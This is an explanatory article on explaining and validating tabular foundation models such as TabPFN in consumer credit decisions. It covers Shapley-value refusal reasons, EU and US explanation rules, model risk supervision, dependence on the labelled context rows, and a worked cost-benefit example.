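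The statute, the regulation and the official interpretation still apply. A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. But it kept the notice duties and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A lender that switches to TabPFN therefore has the same duty as before to give applicants reasons.

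### From Shapley values to a refusal letter

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to derive these reasons from Shapley values:

1. Group related columns into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the predicted log-odds of default, as the factors switch from the reference's values to the refused applicant's.
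4. Name the factors with the largest Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how an applicant could challenge the result. Delinquency (late payments) raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of the available credit) raise them by 4, but only when both are present. Whichever of these two is added second contributes the whole 4, so each contributes 2 on average across the two orders.

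| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting the utilisation figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If the credit bureau had misreported utilisation, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

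Ranking factors by the last column would create a different problem. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that Regulation B does not settle how to rank joint effects, and that a lender using Shapley values has to justify its choice.

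The choice of reference group is also open to challenge. The official interpretation accepts comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, comparisons with all applicants, and any method that gives substantially similar results. In a simulation, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. The fitted model's errors mattered less, since its leading reason matched that of the true risk formula 93% of the time when both used the same comparison group.

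The paper's most pronounced case is an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards:

| Contribution to the gap in log-odds | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap, including four other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of its credit on average, so utilisation did not set the applicant apart. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency too, but the group used only 27% of its credit. Both groups consist of people just above the passing score, so the official interpretation does not clearly rule out either letter.

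An additive model without pairwise terms avoids the problem of joint effects. Switching a factor changes the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are switched, so its Shapley value is the applicant's value on the factor's curve minus the comparison group's average on that curve. This is essentially the method the official interpretation describes. A pairwise term brings the problem back on a small scale. In the additive model of the previous section, missed payments and income together added 0.30 to applicant D's score, and the lender would have to decide how to divide that amount between the two factors.

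Boosted trees and foundation models need the full Shapley calculation, but grouping columns makes it manageable for both. With the columns grouped into six factors, 50 comparisons take 3,200 predictions, which would take about ten seconds at most at the cached speeds Prior Labs reports for TabPFN-3. The lender should keep the labelled rows fixed throughout and should not drop columns, because dropping them would produce an explanation of a different predictor.

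TabPFN's attention weights could also identify the past borrowers whose records influenced a refusal. But telling an applicant that similar borrowers defaulted would probably not satisfy Regulation B, because it does not identify a factor in the applicant's own record.

### Explanations in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

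The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be suitable. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

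A lender can do this with any model by changing the input and running it again. With an additive model, the lender can also read the answer directly from the curves. To rerun a foundation model, the lender needs the same version and the same labelled rows. The general procedure is easy to describe: a network trained on artificial tables compares D with past borrowers. But a lender that rents a secret model may be unable to give a court the details without the supplier's help.

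The AI Act adds a separate right. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, people adversely affected by decisions based on such systems are entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The obligations for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems governing access to essential services, including credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter from the main obligations, so their postponement does not by itself determine when that right applies.

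That date may matter little for lenders, because Article 86(3) limits the right to cases that other EU law does not already cover. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. Besides the data protection rules, Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 gives borrowers a right to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and to human review. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

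### What US bank supervisors expect

Supervisors care more about whether a model is sound than about what a lender tells an applicant. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance mainly applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

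Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design makes sense, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it in use. If the model's theory is hard to evaluate, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. It can do both for boosted trees and foundation models. With an additive model, it can also inspect every curve.

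The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and does not mention tabular foundation models. A network that only estimates a probability of default most naturally counts as non-generative AI, so a bank should probably assume that the guidance applies. The guidance also covers purchased models. A bank is expected to understand their design, development data and performance, even when it cannot see the code.

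Prior Labs deliberately does not describe how TabPFN-3.5-Plus, the enhanced commercial version of its model, works. An openly documented model such as TabICLv2 would be easier to validate in this respect.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so the expectations may change again.

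These are the main differences between the three kinds of model:

| Task | Additive model | Boosted trees | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give principal reasons | Read them from the curves; divide any pairwise terms | Compute Shapley values and defend the choices behind them | The same, with the labelled rows fixed |
| Show the effect of different data | Recalculate the sum | Run the model again | Run the same version again with the same rows |
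| Validate the design | Inspect each term | Test it and compare it with other models | The same, but the supplier may withhold details |
| Repeat an old decision | Keep the model and the applicant's data | Keep the model and the applicant's data | Also keep the labelled rows and their order |

Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, generally for 25 months. It is debatable whether this includes the labelled rows a foundation model uses, but the lender could not reproduce the decision without them.

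### When the data are part of the model

A boosted-tree model stays the same until someone retrains it. A foundation model's weights are fixed too, but its predictions depend on the labelled rows supplied as context. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that some of these networks predict by a weighted vote of the labelled rows, while others use an average for each class. Interventions inside the networks confirmed this.

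Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, and past defaulters hold 19% of the voting weight for D. The lender then adds a row for a recent defaulter who resembles D, and the row receives a weight equal to 2% of the previous total. The defaulters' share becomes 0.21/1.02, or 20.6%, so the lender now refuses D. This ignores any effect of the new row on the network's earlier layers. Deleting a past borrower's data at their request could change a decision in the same way.

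Every update to the rows therefore creates a new model for validation purposes. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI agents in banking, tests of a language model in one set-up do not carry over to a deployment that supplies the model's rules differently. A lender could freeze the rows, test each planned update against the old set, and release the update only if it passes.

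The networks' predictions can also depend on the order of the table's rows, columns and classes. The mechanistic study traced this sensitivity to particular parameters, which the researchers could remove without losing accuracy. In a network that still has those parameters, exporting the same records with the columns reordered could slightly change D's score. TabPFN averages over several orders, which should reduce the effect but may not eliminate it.

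A hosted model can also change when the supplier updates it, and TabPFN-3.5 came four months after TabPFN-3. Even if a newer version is more accurate on average, it may move some applicants across a cut-off the lender chose for the old one. The lender should therefore insist on a fixed version or run the model on its own machines, which Prior Labs' commercial licence allows.

A network pretrained on synthetic tables has no real borrowers' records in its weights and cannot have memorised a public test dataset, whereas a language model may have. But synthetic pretraining doesn't protect the lender's own rows, which the lender may have to send to the model's host, or prevent leakage from a badly chosen split or a column filled in after the default.

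The synthetic tables also build assumptions into the network that the lender did not choose. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted these assumptions towards wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories. They should affect predictions most when the lender has few labelled rows. Boosted trees have built-in assumptions too, but a lender has more control over them. XGBoost, for instance, can enforce a rule that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Ordinary in-context learning does not train the network on the lender's records, so there is no training step in which the lender could impose such a rule.

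### A current deployment

SAP, whose software many companies use for accounting and purchasing, bought Prior Labs in July 2026. On 15 September, SAP (2026) announced that customers could use TabPFN-3.5 Plus in SAP AI Core, its platform for running AI models. SAP suggests using it for tasks such as forecasting cash flow and predicting late payments, supplier risk and customer losses.

The announcement promises accurate predictions from raw business tables, including ones with missing values, without training, tuning or preprocessing. It does not promise explanations of individual predictions or mention any way to produce reasons for a refusal. A customer could calculate Shapley values by querying the model repeatedly, but should check before signing that the contract and price allow thousands of predictions per explanation.

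Whether a customer needs explanations depends on how it uses the prediction. Planning cash flow with a forecast of late payments does not deny anyone credit. A US supplier that uses the same forecast to deny a business buyer time to pay is making a credit decision under Regulation B, though the regulation's notice rules are looser for trade credit than for consumer credit.

### Is the extra accuracy worth the cost?

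Suppose a US lender is considering replacing an additive model with a foundation model. With the same number of approvals, it expects 20 fewer defaults a year. All the figures here are invented:

| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 20 fewer defaults at $8,000 each | +160,000 |
| Extra validation and monitoring | −90,000 |
| 150 more disputed refusals at $300 each | −45,000 |
| Net benefit | +25,000 |

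The lender needs to prevent at least 17 defaults to come out ahead. If a test on later loans showed only 12 fewer defaults, the lender would lose $39,000 a year. The table leaves out the interest from the 20 reliable borrowers who would get loans in place of the defaulters, and the harm to any reliable applicants whom the new model wrongly refuses.

A lender that already uses boosted trees would face lower extra costs, because it already has to derive reasons from Shapley values, but it would probably gain less accuracy too. Even additive models came close to the best model on TabArena's credit tables, so this lender should not assume a gain of 20 defaults without testing for it.

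The lender would find it hard to confirm the gain by comparing defaults from one year to the next. If it makes 10,000 loans a year and 4% default, chance alone typically moves the number of defaults by about 20. Scoring the same past applicants with both models gives a much more precise comparison.

### Checks that do not need an explanation

A lender can learn a good deal about whether to trust a model without explaining any of its predictions:

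- **Test it on later loans.** The lender should use a temporal split, keeping the later loans out of a foundation model's context too, and a grouped split before entering a new region. Both still leave out the applicants it refused. In the simulation from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 8.7% of all applicants would have defaulted, but only 3.3% of those whom an earlier policy had approved.
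- **Check calibration.** Of the applicants given a 10% risk, about 10% should default. The choice of labelled rows can upset this. If 5% of borrowers default but half of the supplied rows are defaulters, the odds of default in those rows are 19 times too high. A model that takes them at face value would turn a true risk of 10% into 68%.
- **Compare errors between groups.** A good average can hide a model that wrongly predicts default for many reliable young borrowers, or for those in one region. The lender should report the number of people in each group, because error rates in small groups vary a lot by chance.
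- **Monitor the model in use.** Defaults take months or years to appear, so the lender should also watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the refusal rate or in applicants' incomes.
- **Rescore a fixed set of applicants.** The lender can store a thousand old applications and run them through the model every day. If the scores change when nobody has planned an update, the supplier may have changed the version, or someone may have altered the labelled rows.
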